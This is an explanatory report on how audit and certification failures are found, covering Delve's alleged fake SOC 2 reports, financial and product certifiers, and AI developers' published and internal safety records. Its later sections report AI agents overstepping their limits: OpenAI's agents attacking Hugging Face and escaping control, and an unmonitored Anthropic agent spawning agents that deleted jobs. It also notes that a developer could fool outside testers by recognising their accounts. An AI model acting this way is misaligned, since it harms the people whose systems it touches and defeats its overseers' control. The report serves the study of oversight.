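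Comparing the wording of reports is a powerful check that takes little effort. An auditor may need a sample of 149 to find a control that fails 2% of the time, but any two of the 259 Type 2 drafts would have been enough to raise questions. A fabricator can easily defeat this check by using a language model to reword the same empty report for each client. To catch a more careful fabricator, a reviewer should compare the reported results and ask whether it's plausible that so many companies had no incidents, departures or mistakes.

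Outsiders could apply this check to the Illinois audits by comparing one audit firm's published reports on several developers, if the redactions leave the tests and results readable.

### What has happened since

The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) quotes what it says is a leaked message from Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan: "We have asked Delve to leave YC". The message cites a breakdown of trust, which may refer to more than the audits. DeepDelver had also accused Delve of passing off another company's open-source software as its own. Kaushik replied that the software's licence allowed commercial use and that Delve had substantially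 rebuilt it.

Several clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced that they were moving to competitors, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Delve offered its customers free new audits and penetration tests and put them in direct contact with their auditors. In April, Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that the company had grown too fast and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve stopped all automation that touched audits and removed audit firms that didn't meet its standards, though in its first denial it had called the firms in its network established and widely used. These changes suggest that Delve saw weaknesses in its process, but Kaushik continued to deny the allegations of fraud.

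Compliance Hub Wiki covers five lawsuits over a data breach at Mercor, a company that had worked with Meta and other AI developers, and says one class action connects the breach to Delve. *Deboni v. Mercor.io*, filed in a federal court in California on 1 April, names only Mercor as a defendant. Chio wrote in May that the allegations against Delve remained unproven, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on them since.

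It isn't obvious which regulator should act. Oliver, an accountant, points out that state boards license individual CPAs, the AICPA oversees its members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission gets involved when public companies are affected. Most of Delve's clients are private.

### Peer review of the auditors

The profession's main check on SOC 2 auditors is peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work, normally every three years. A firm that issues SOC 2 reports needs what the AICPA calls a System Review. According to SOC2Auditors, the reviewer assesses the firm's whole system of quality control and tests a cross-section of its engagements. Reviewers read the auditor's files to see whether the work met professional standards. Unlike the engineers in Gujarat, they don't go back to the client and repeat the tests.

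An audit firm under review generally chooses and pays its reviewer, just as a client chooses and pays its auditor. An AICPA guide for firms (2026) includes advice on what to ask when selecting a reviewer and where to find a list of firms that want the work. However, a separate body has to accept each completed review.

The AICPA knew about the risk before DeepDelver's post. It had alerted reviewers to particular risks in SOC work in December 2022, according to Maner Costerisan's *Completing Peer Review Engagement Profiles*. On 1 February 2026, its magazine warned that promises of "fast and easy" reports threatened the reports' credibility. In April, Pawlicki said the biggest problem was software vendors that allegedly promised clean opinions and drafted boilerplate reports for a CPA to sign without doing any work. Pawlicki didn't name Delve, and said most companies hire credible auditors.

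The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* summarises a new alert issued to reviewers in May. In it, the AICPA warns that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's timelines seem unreasonable or there are other signs of trouble, reviewers may need to select several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the auditor didn't adapt them to each client, the work is "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its quality system or pay for an outside review of completed work. The AICPA also planned, from 1 June, to contact the leaders of these reviews early in the process.

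Comparing five files should catch the kind of repetition that DeepDelver found. But a firm could sign hundreds of reports in the three years between reviews, and buyers would have relied on them before the next review. Peer review also doesn't cover firms that never enrol. Pawlicki says that CPAs who sign fraudulent reports outside the programme, and people who falsely present themselves as CPAs, are breaking state law, but someone has to find them before the law can be enforced.

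Finding bad work doesn't always stop it either. Oliver cites BF Borgers, an accounting firm that the Securities and Exchange Commission eventually charged with fabricating audit documents used in more than 1,500 filings. PCAOB inspectors had found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 Borgers audits they examined, yet the firm faced few consequences for years.

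## Who finds the failures that certification misses

The person who exposed Delve worked at one of its former clients, not at an audit firm or a regulator. Employees, customers and journalists also expose many other frauds, although any count of who exposes frauds omits those that were never exposed.

### Tips and audits

Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) publishes a survey of frauds its members have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people used their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. Tips revealed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and external audits 2%. Over half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers.

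Although 83% of the employers had external audits of their accounts, the auditors were the first to find no more than about 3% of the frauds. They weren't necessarily negligent. An auditor of accounts looks for errors large enough to mislead investors, and the median fraud in the survey cost $104,000. Tips also tended to expose frauds sooner, typically after 12 months, compared with 18 months for external auditors.

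These shares describe the cases that investigators chose to submit, which may not be typical. An employer may be more likely to call an investigator after a tip than after an accountant quietly corrects a suspicious payment.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They tried to include every such case that had led to a shareholder lawsuit between 1996 and 2004. For each case, they read about 800 news items to find out who first brought the alleged fraud to light. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press had called the whistleblower.

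In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's leadership exposed the fraud. Employees did so in 17% of these, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) in 14.5%, the media and industry regulators in 13% each, and auditors in 10.5%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, did so in only 7%.

### What whistleblowers risk and gain

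Dyck and colleagues think employees are good at finding failures because they come across evidence in their normal work, while an outsider has to search for it. But speaking up can put their jobs at risk. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

Money seems to encourage employees to expose fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep 15–30% of what it recovers, and health care companies do much of their business with the government. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect, though their data cover only about two years after the change. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI developers but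 gives them no share of the penalties.

Auditors have a financial reason to stay quiet about a client's fraud. Half of those who exposed it lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of those whose client's fraud came out some other way. Yet auditors' share of fraud revelations rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. A low share in one period therefore doesn't show that auditors can't find fraud.

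### Frauds missing from the count

Dyck and colleagues point out that their method misses frauds that nobody caught and frauds that a company stopped before they became public. It also can't measure how many frauds a check prevented.

Audits could do more by preventing fraud than by detecting it. Suppose managers at 100 companies consider a fraud, and the prospect of an audit deters 60. Of the 40 who go ahead, employees expose eight, auditors expose four, and 28 escape detection. Auditors would account for only four of the 12 exposed frauds, even though audits had prevented 60. Similarly, in Olken's study of Indonesian roads, the promise of an audit reduced missing spending, although auditors rarely found enough to punish anyone.

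The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen gives a rough idea of how many frauds go undetected. After the Enron scandal, journalists, investors and replacement auditors looked much harder at Andersen's other clients. Frauds that had started before the scandal then came to light about three times as often at those companies as at others. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, ordinary scrutiny was catching at most about a third of such frauds. This rate covers all the checks together, including employees and the press, so it doesn't measure how well auditors did on their own.

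### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, checks auditors more directly by reading the files behind a selection of their audits. It published its latest reports on the six largest firms on 13 August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies:

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
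|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

An audit is deficient when the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still have been correct. In one of the three deficient Deloitte audits, for example, the auditors tested too small a sample of a business unit's revenue, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection: Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026).

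The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. This doesn't show that the other accounts were correct. PCAOB inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but have no direct access to its managers or books, so they often can't tell whether the accounts are wrong.

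The percentages don't represent all of a firm's work either. Of the 64 Deloitte audits, the PCAOB picked 48 because they looked risky and 12 at random. All three deficient audits were among those 48.

The recent improvement may be partly an illusion. The combined rate for the Big Four, the first four firms in the table, fell from 20% to 8% in a year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that such a fall would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times, and that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14–17%. Under the second Trump administration, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget, so the regulator may have removed findings it would once have published. The post describes this explanation as speculation. EY attributes its results to a $1 billion investment in technology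 and staff.

Even with these doubts, investors know more about financial auditors than the public will know about AI auditors in Illinois, because the state's audit law doesn't create a body to inspect the auditors' files.

### Four approvals that failed

The PCAOB can find a poorly supported audit opinion before anyone is hurt. In four well-known cases, a certifier or regulator approved something dangerous or illegal, and the problem came to light another way.

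| Case | What the certifier approved | What it looked at | What it could have looked at | Who found the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP breast implants | The maker's quality system and the implant's design | Procedures and documents, on announced visits | Gel purchases compared with output, or the factory on an unannounced visit | French health regulator |
| Volkswagen diesel cars | Exhaust emissions | Results of a standard laboratory test | Emissions on the road | University engineers |
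| Boeing 737 MAX | The aircraft's design | Safety analyses, many of them reviewed by Boeing staff | The final version of a flight-control program | Crash investigators |
| Ali Enterprises, Karachi | Working conditions, including health and safety | The factory and its records, through a local subcontractor | Whether workers could leave by every exit on an ordinary day | Nobody, until the fire |

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had approval to fill its implants with a medical silicone gel called Nusil. From October 2002 it also used an unapproved gel. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland checked PIP 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 and found no breach, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin.

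Two simple checks by TÜV's auditors would probably have exposed the fraud. The first was to compare PIP's purchases of Nusil gel with the number of implants it made. In 2004, PIP bought no Nusil gel but made about 20,000 implants, according to the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*, 2023). PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its purchasing database but had not falsified the Nusil entries. The second check was to visit unannounced, since PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

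Harm to patients was a slower signal. Doctors noticed unusually high rupture rates, according to DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021), but TÜV argued in court that reported ruptures had been similar to those for other makers' implants until late 2009. The French health regulator inspected the factory in March 2010 and found the wrong gel.

In August 2012, the Italian certifier RINA certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. A local company had carried out the audit for RINA. About three weeks later, a fire killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. A Pakistani court found in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire, but that doesn't explain why so many people couldn't get out. An auditor who saw unlocked exits during a visit, or read a procedure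 requiring them, wouldn't necessarily know whether the exits were locked on other days.

Volkswagen cheated on a test of exhaust emissions that regulators required, though a measurement should be much harder to fake than paperwork. The laboratory test followed a fixed pattern of speeds, and the car's wheels turned on rollers while the steering wheel barely moved. Volkswagen's software recognised these conditions and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test.

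Engineers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagen models emitted between five and 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, although the same cars had passed in a laboratory. The engineers did not know the cause. Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year before admitting in September 2015 that it had installed the software.

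An AI developer that recognised an outside tester's accounts could cheat in a similar way by routing the tester's requests through a working filter.

**Boeing.** The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve work on its behalf. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the tail to about four times the original limit, and key FAA staff didn't learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

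Boeing's authorised employees had excellent access, but their careers depended on the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a US House committee later disclosed, 39% of respondents said they had perceived possible undue pressure. The FAA also relied on Boeing for information. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements.

More checks of the same kind might not have helped in any of these cases. TÜV had already visited PIP 13 times, and a Volkswagen would have passed the laboratory test no matter how often someone repeated it. To be useful, an extra check had to produce information the maker hadn't prepared for the certifier.

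### "That was not our job"

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that the company's task was to check PIP's procedures rather than the finished implants. The Court of Justice of the European Union had largely taken the same view in 2017, ruling that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the maker's business records. But the court also ruled that a certifier with evidence that a device might break the rules had to take all the steps necessary to do its job.

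French judges have disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. An appeal ruling cleared the company in 2015 (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). Another in 2021 held it liable and accepted claims from 13,456 women (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021).

TÜV argued that comparing gel with implants would have been complicated because PIP bought many materials and kept stocks. It also said it had no reason to suspect fraud. In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department, and the lack of any gel purchases in 2004 was an obvious warning. However, the lower court had held TÜV responsible for implants made from April 2001, before the fraud began, so the judges sent the question of damages to another court.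 According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), further rulings in 2024 held that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections or inspections prompted by the facts.

TÜV Rheinland also stresses that criminal courts found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud. That is consistent with the finding of negligence, because TÜV Rheinland also overlooked a discrepancy that PIP had left visible.

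The FAA's acting head defended delegation to Congress in 2019 by saying the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself. American law also protects the agency. In 1984, in a case about a fire on an older Boeing aircraft, the Supreme Court ruled that people couldn't sue the government over the FAA's decision to spot-check manufacturers rather than inspect everything.

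The emissions regulators had also run or accepted the test their rules required. The main American prosecution was of Volkswagen, which pleaded guilty in 2017. The European Union began requiring road tests for new models that year. RINA denied responsibility for the deaths in Karachi. The best-known lawsuit over the fire was against KiK, the factory's main customer. A German court dismissed it in 2019 because the claims were too late, so the case didn't settle what an auditor owes a factory's workers.

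A certifier can fairly defend itself by pointing to the narrow scope of its work, but that narrow scope can still leave the public badly informed. A woman choosing an implant would have cared about the gel inside it, whether or not the certifier's contract covered the gel.

### Why four scandals can't give a failure rate

The four cases alone don't establish a failure rate. Four failures would be a rate of 4% if certifiers had approved 100 products in all, or 0.004% if they had approved 100,000, and either rate would be higher if other failures remain hidden.

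Choosing famous failures also skews the evidence about who finds them. If TÜV's auditors had noticed the missing gel purchases in 2004, they could have withdrawn the certificate, and PIP would probably have been a minor story. In a list of certification scandals, someone other than the certifier will almost always have discovered the problem, even if certifiers catch most problems early.

Estimating a failure rate would require independently measuring a random sample of certified products or factories, as the backchecks in Gujarat did. Nobody has done this for AI developers.

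## What public documents show about AI companies' compliance

Without such measurements, outsiders mostly judge AI developers by what the developers publish. Some researchers use this material to score the developers. Others look for missing documents or contradictions between a company's documents.

### Scoring the White House promises

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024, not on leaks or press reports. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed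 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

A company earned a point if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised. It got zero if the documents were too weak or the researchers found none. Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 53%, or 16 of the 30 points. For the other 14 points, a reader can't tell whether the company broke its promise or kept it without writing about it. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, so they didn't break a promise by publishing nothing about the other seven.

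This matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company has a good reason not to tell thieves how it guards its models. (The average for this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its main text. Only the lower figure is possible with 11 zeros and no full marks.)

High scores can also be weak evidence of safety practice. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child exploitation.

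Suppose one developer runs a filter for biological weapons requests but never mentions it, and another describes its filter in detail but has had it switched off for a month. A method that relies on published documents would rate the second developer higher.

### Two regular indexes

Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose about their models and how those models are built and used. The index has 100 indicators, and a developer gets no point for an indicator if it doesn't disclose the information. That is fair in an index of transparency, but a developer could score well by openly describing weak safeguards.

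Developers' average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), where IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. New indicators and newly included companies may explain some of the fall. Developers can also raise their scores by cooperating. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers contacted 19 developers, and 14 supplied reports on the indicators.

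The 2025 index found that companies tend to publish the results of their safety tests but disclose less about their methods and what role outsiders played. Readers need those details to judge whether the results are credible.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to grade safety itself. Its July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Reviewers award letter grades instead of adding up yes-or-no points, so missing evidence carries no fixed penalty, but it still counts against a company because ten of the indicators concern information sharing.

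| Study | Companies | Lowest and highest score | Average | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) | 53% | Zero for the indicator |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | 13 | 14 (xAI, Midjourney) to 95 (IBM), out of 100 | 40 | Zero for the indicator |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 | 0.33 (Mistral) to 2.66 (Anthropic), out of 4.3 | 1.27 | Left to reviewers, except where disclosure is itself the indicator |

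In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing but only a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could escape human control. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also scored lower on existential safety than on information sharing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautions that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

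Companies also rank differently on transparency and on the White House commitments. IBM scored far above every other company in the 2025 transparency index but only 53% on the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places on the commitments, but the five included in the 2025 transparency index ranked in the middle. The index suggests that major companies may try to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one. None of the three studies compared the documents with what happened inside the companies, so they can't give a detection rate.

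### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A close reading of two documents sometimes leads to a specific accusation. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required. That could violate California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

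The missing safeguards were those against misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The dispute turns on two neighbouring columns of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For High cybersecurity capability, the columns contain:

| Column | Relevant wording |
|---|---|
| Associated risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass OpenAI's controls could compromise its ability to manage all other risks |
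| Safeguards | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. The Midas Project argued that the High rating alone should have triggered the safeguards, and the safeguards column mentions no other condition. OpenAI reads the columns together and concludes that the safeguards are necessary only for a model that also has long-range autonomy. OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model, and promised to clarify what it meant.

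The Midas Project's reading seems more natural, because a condition that limits a requirement should appear beside the requirement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. But another table in the framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. It lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response when a model has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. That entry would add little for cybersecurity if the High rating alone triggered the safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary from April 2025, ten months before the dispute, also used the word "probably" when it listed the misalignment safeguards for cybersecurity.

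Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company complied only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitute tests. Its spokesperson said internal experts had backed those tests with their own judgement. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already had the world's best scores on benchmarks of autonomous work. According to OpenAI's own system card, US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. This makes it harder to assume that the model lacked autonomy, although the testers weren't watching an unsupervised attack.

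There are therefore four possibilities:

| | The model lacked long-range autonomy | The model had it |
|---|---|---|
| Every High cybersecurity model needs the safeguards | Breach | Breach |
| Only High models with long-range autonomy need them | No breach | Breach |

The table is based on the assumption that OpenAI's safeguards fell short of the required standard. OpenAI comes close to conceding this in its system card, which describes monitoring of how staff used the model but says the monitoring happened after the fact and wouldn't have been adequate for the framework's report on internal risks.

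Three of the four outcomes are breaches, but that doesn't make a breach 75% likely, and outsiders can't tell which outcome is true. A court could settle what the framework means, but if it chose OpenAI's reading, it would still need a measurement of autonomy that OpenAI says it doesn't have. In Zhao's terms, the framework lacks a rule for reaching a verdict, so the claim that OpenAI followed it is undecidable.

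The California attorney general's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, the state appears to have taken no public enforcement action under SB 53 over the release. It did sue OpenAI in November over a July attack by the company's experimental AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. However, the title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

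The Hugging Face attack led to a second argument about the same framework. Encode and the Midas Project suggested that the models involved had reached "Critical", the level above High, at which OpenAI must halt development until it has specified strong enough safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the definition doesn't give a number for "many". *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about the models' level.

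### Late model cards and a broken threshold

Developers usually publish a model card or system card, which describes a model's tests and limits, when they release a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its card about three weeks later. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. In both cases anyone could see that the card was missing at release, but whether the company was obliged to publish one depended on how it had classified the model.

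A later case concerned whether an updated model was still the same model. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's account of it. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance".

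A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had done additional ones. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. This is plausible, but the public documents can't prove it. If Google did run the additional evaluations, it may have broken at most a promise to publish them on time.

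The clearest contradiction came from xAI. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, it published a full framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. It had published both numbers, so readers could find the conflict without inside access. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. The threshold may have led xAI to improve the model, or xAI may have trained or tested it with the threshold in mind.

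Comparing versions of a document can also show that a company has weakened a commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or removed commitments to pause. Gallagher adds that Anthropic had written a separate, less detailed framework to satisfy SB 53, which leaves its fuller policy without legal force. Because the companies changed the commitments themselves, these examples don't show a gap between statement and practice.

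Outsiders are less able to check whether a company judged its own models fairly. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, but readers can't confirm this from the published conclusions alone.

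### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required outside audits of some AI tools since 2023, when Local Law 144 took effect. Employers that use automated tools to choose candidates must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law and its rules leave auditors to decide how they get access to the tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it.

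In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for 391 employers' audits and notices to candidates, as a job applicant might. They found audits for 18 employers and notices for 13. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no posted audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. Employers don't have to publish their reasoning, so outsiders can't tell which explanation applies.

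Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, so if a tool picks 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. Perhaps most tools are fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

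The city's enforcement agency did little better with public information. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies. If all 17 were real and included the agency's one, the agency detected at most 6% of the cases at these companies. The true rate could be higher if some of the 17 were lawful, or lower if the Comptroller's staff also missed cases.

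DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints. The agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI. Job applicants would have no reason to complain in those cases. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

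Illinois's audit law for frontier developers should be easier to enforce from outside than New York's. It uses revenue and computing power to define which companies must publish an audit, so a missing report from a company that clearly qualifies would be strong evidence of a violation. But the computing power behind a model is often secret, so borderline cases could be just as hard as New York's.

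### Gaps that public reading can find

Readers can reliably find a missing document or a missed deadline if a rule specifies who must publish what, and by when. They can also find contradictions between two published statements, such as xAI's threshold and its test score. If the wording is loose, they may find only grounds to dispute whether a company complied, as with GPT-5.3-Codex.

People who read only public documents are very unlikely to discover that a filter failed for a week, or that a company ran a safety test badly but described it well. In its November complaint, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state learned that number through an investigation, and says OpenAI still refuses to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

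Vague promises are harder to break than precise ones. Counting the breaches that outsiders find could therefore make xAI, which published a precise threshold, look less compliant than a company that promised only to take honesty into account.

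## Failures found in AI companies' own records

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filter for biological weapons requests was off for about 50,000 people. Readers of its public documents could not have known this until Anthropic disclosed the lapse in a 186-page Risk Report in August 2026. That report and other disclosures from Anthropic and OpenAI give some idea of how soon a company can find a failure through its own records and how much it can reconstruct afterwards.

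### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic uses outside vendors whose workers talk to its models and rate the answers. Its safeguards plan from May 2025 lists filters, which it calls real-time classifiers, as the first measure. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters blocked nothing in the vendors' traffic for the next eleven months. In that time the workers had about 133 million exchanges with the models.

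The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and stopped the system from logging suspicious requests or sending them for review. The log of flagged requests therefore had no entries for this traffic, just as it would if none of the 50,000 people had asked a dangerous question.

The empty log might still have raised suspicion if someone had compared it with the number of exchanges. Some of the workers were red-teamers, who are paid to try to get dangerous answers from a model. A working filter would almost certainly have flagged some of their requests.

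Neither The Next Web nor *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document, explains how Anthropic discovered the gap. A tip may have helped, since an outsider alerted Anthropic to a separate problem on the same platforms in April 2026, the month the gap closed. A few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, with no biological filter. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

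Anthropic then checked a second record, its stored transcripts, to find out what had happened while the filter was off. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent during the period and look for harmful biology. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

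Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It reasoned that someone building a weapon would need repeated help over weeks.

That conclusion is plausible, but Sonnet may have overlooked dangerous conversations, and the red-teaming transcripts got the lightest check although they were the best place for an attacker to hide. Anthropic admits that, before April 2026, a would-be attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If one of the 378 red-teaming transcripts came from such a person, a random sample of 30 would have had only an 8% chance of including it.

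The lapse also made an earlier self-assessment wrong. In its first Risk Report, published in February while the filter was still off, Anthropic didn't consider the vendors' platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its February risk estimate for known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It also now thinks it's more likely that it has similar gaps it doesn't know about.

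### When damage is the alarm

In another incident from the August report, Anthropic had no second record to search. An employee whose AI use the company did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster (a group of linked computers) with access to very sensitive resources. The agent started other unmonitored agents, one of which deleted many computing jobs. Staff discovered the deletion because the jobs were missing.

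Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record. Companies also can't rely on damage to reveal such failures. If the agent had copied files instead of deleting jobs, everything would have kept running and perhaps nobody would have investigated.

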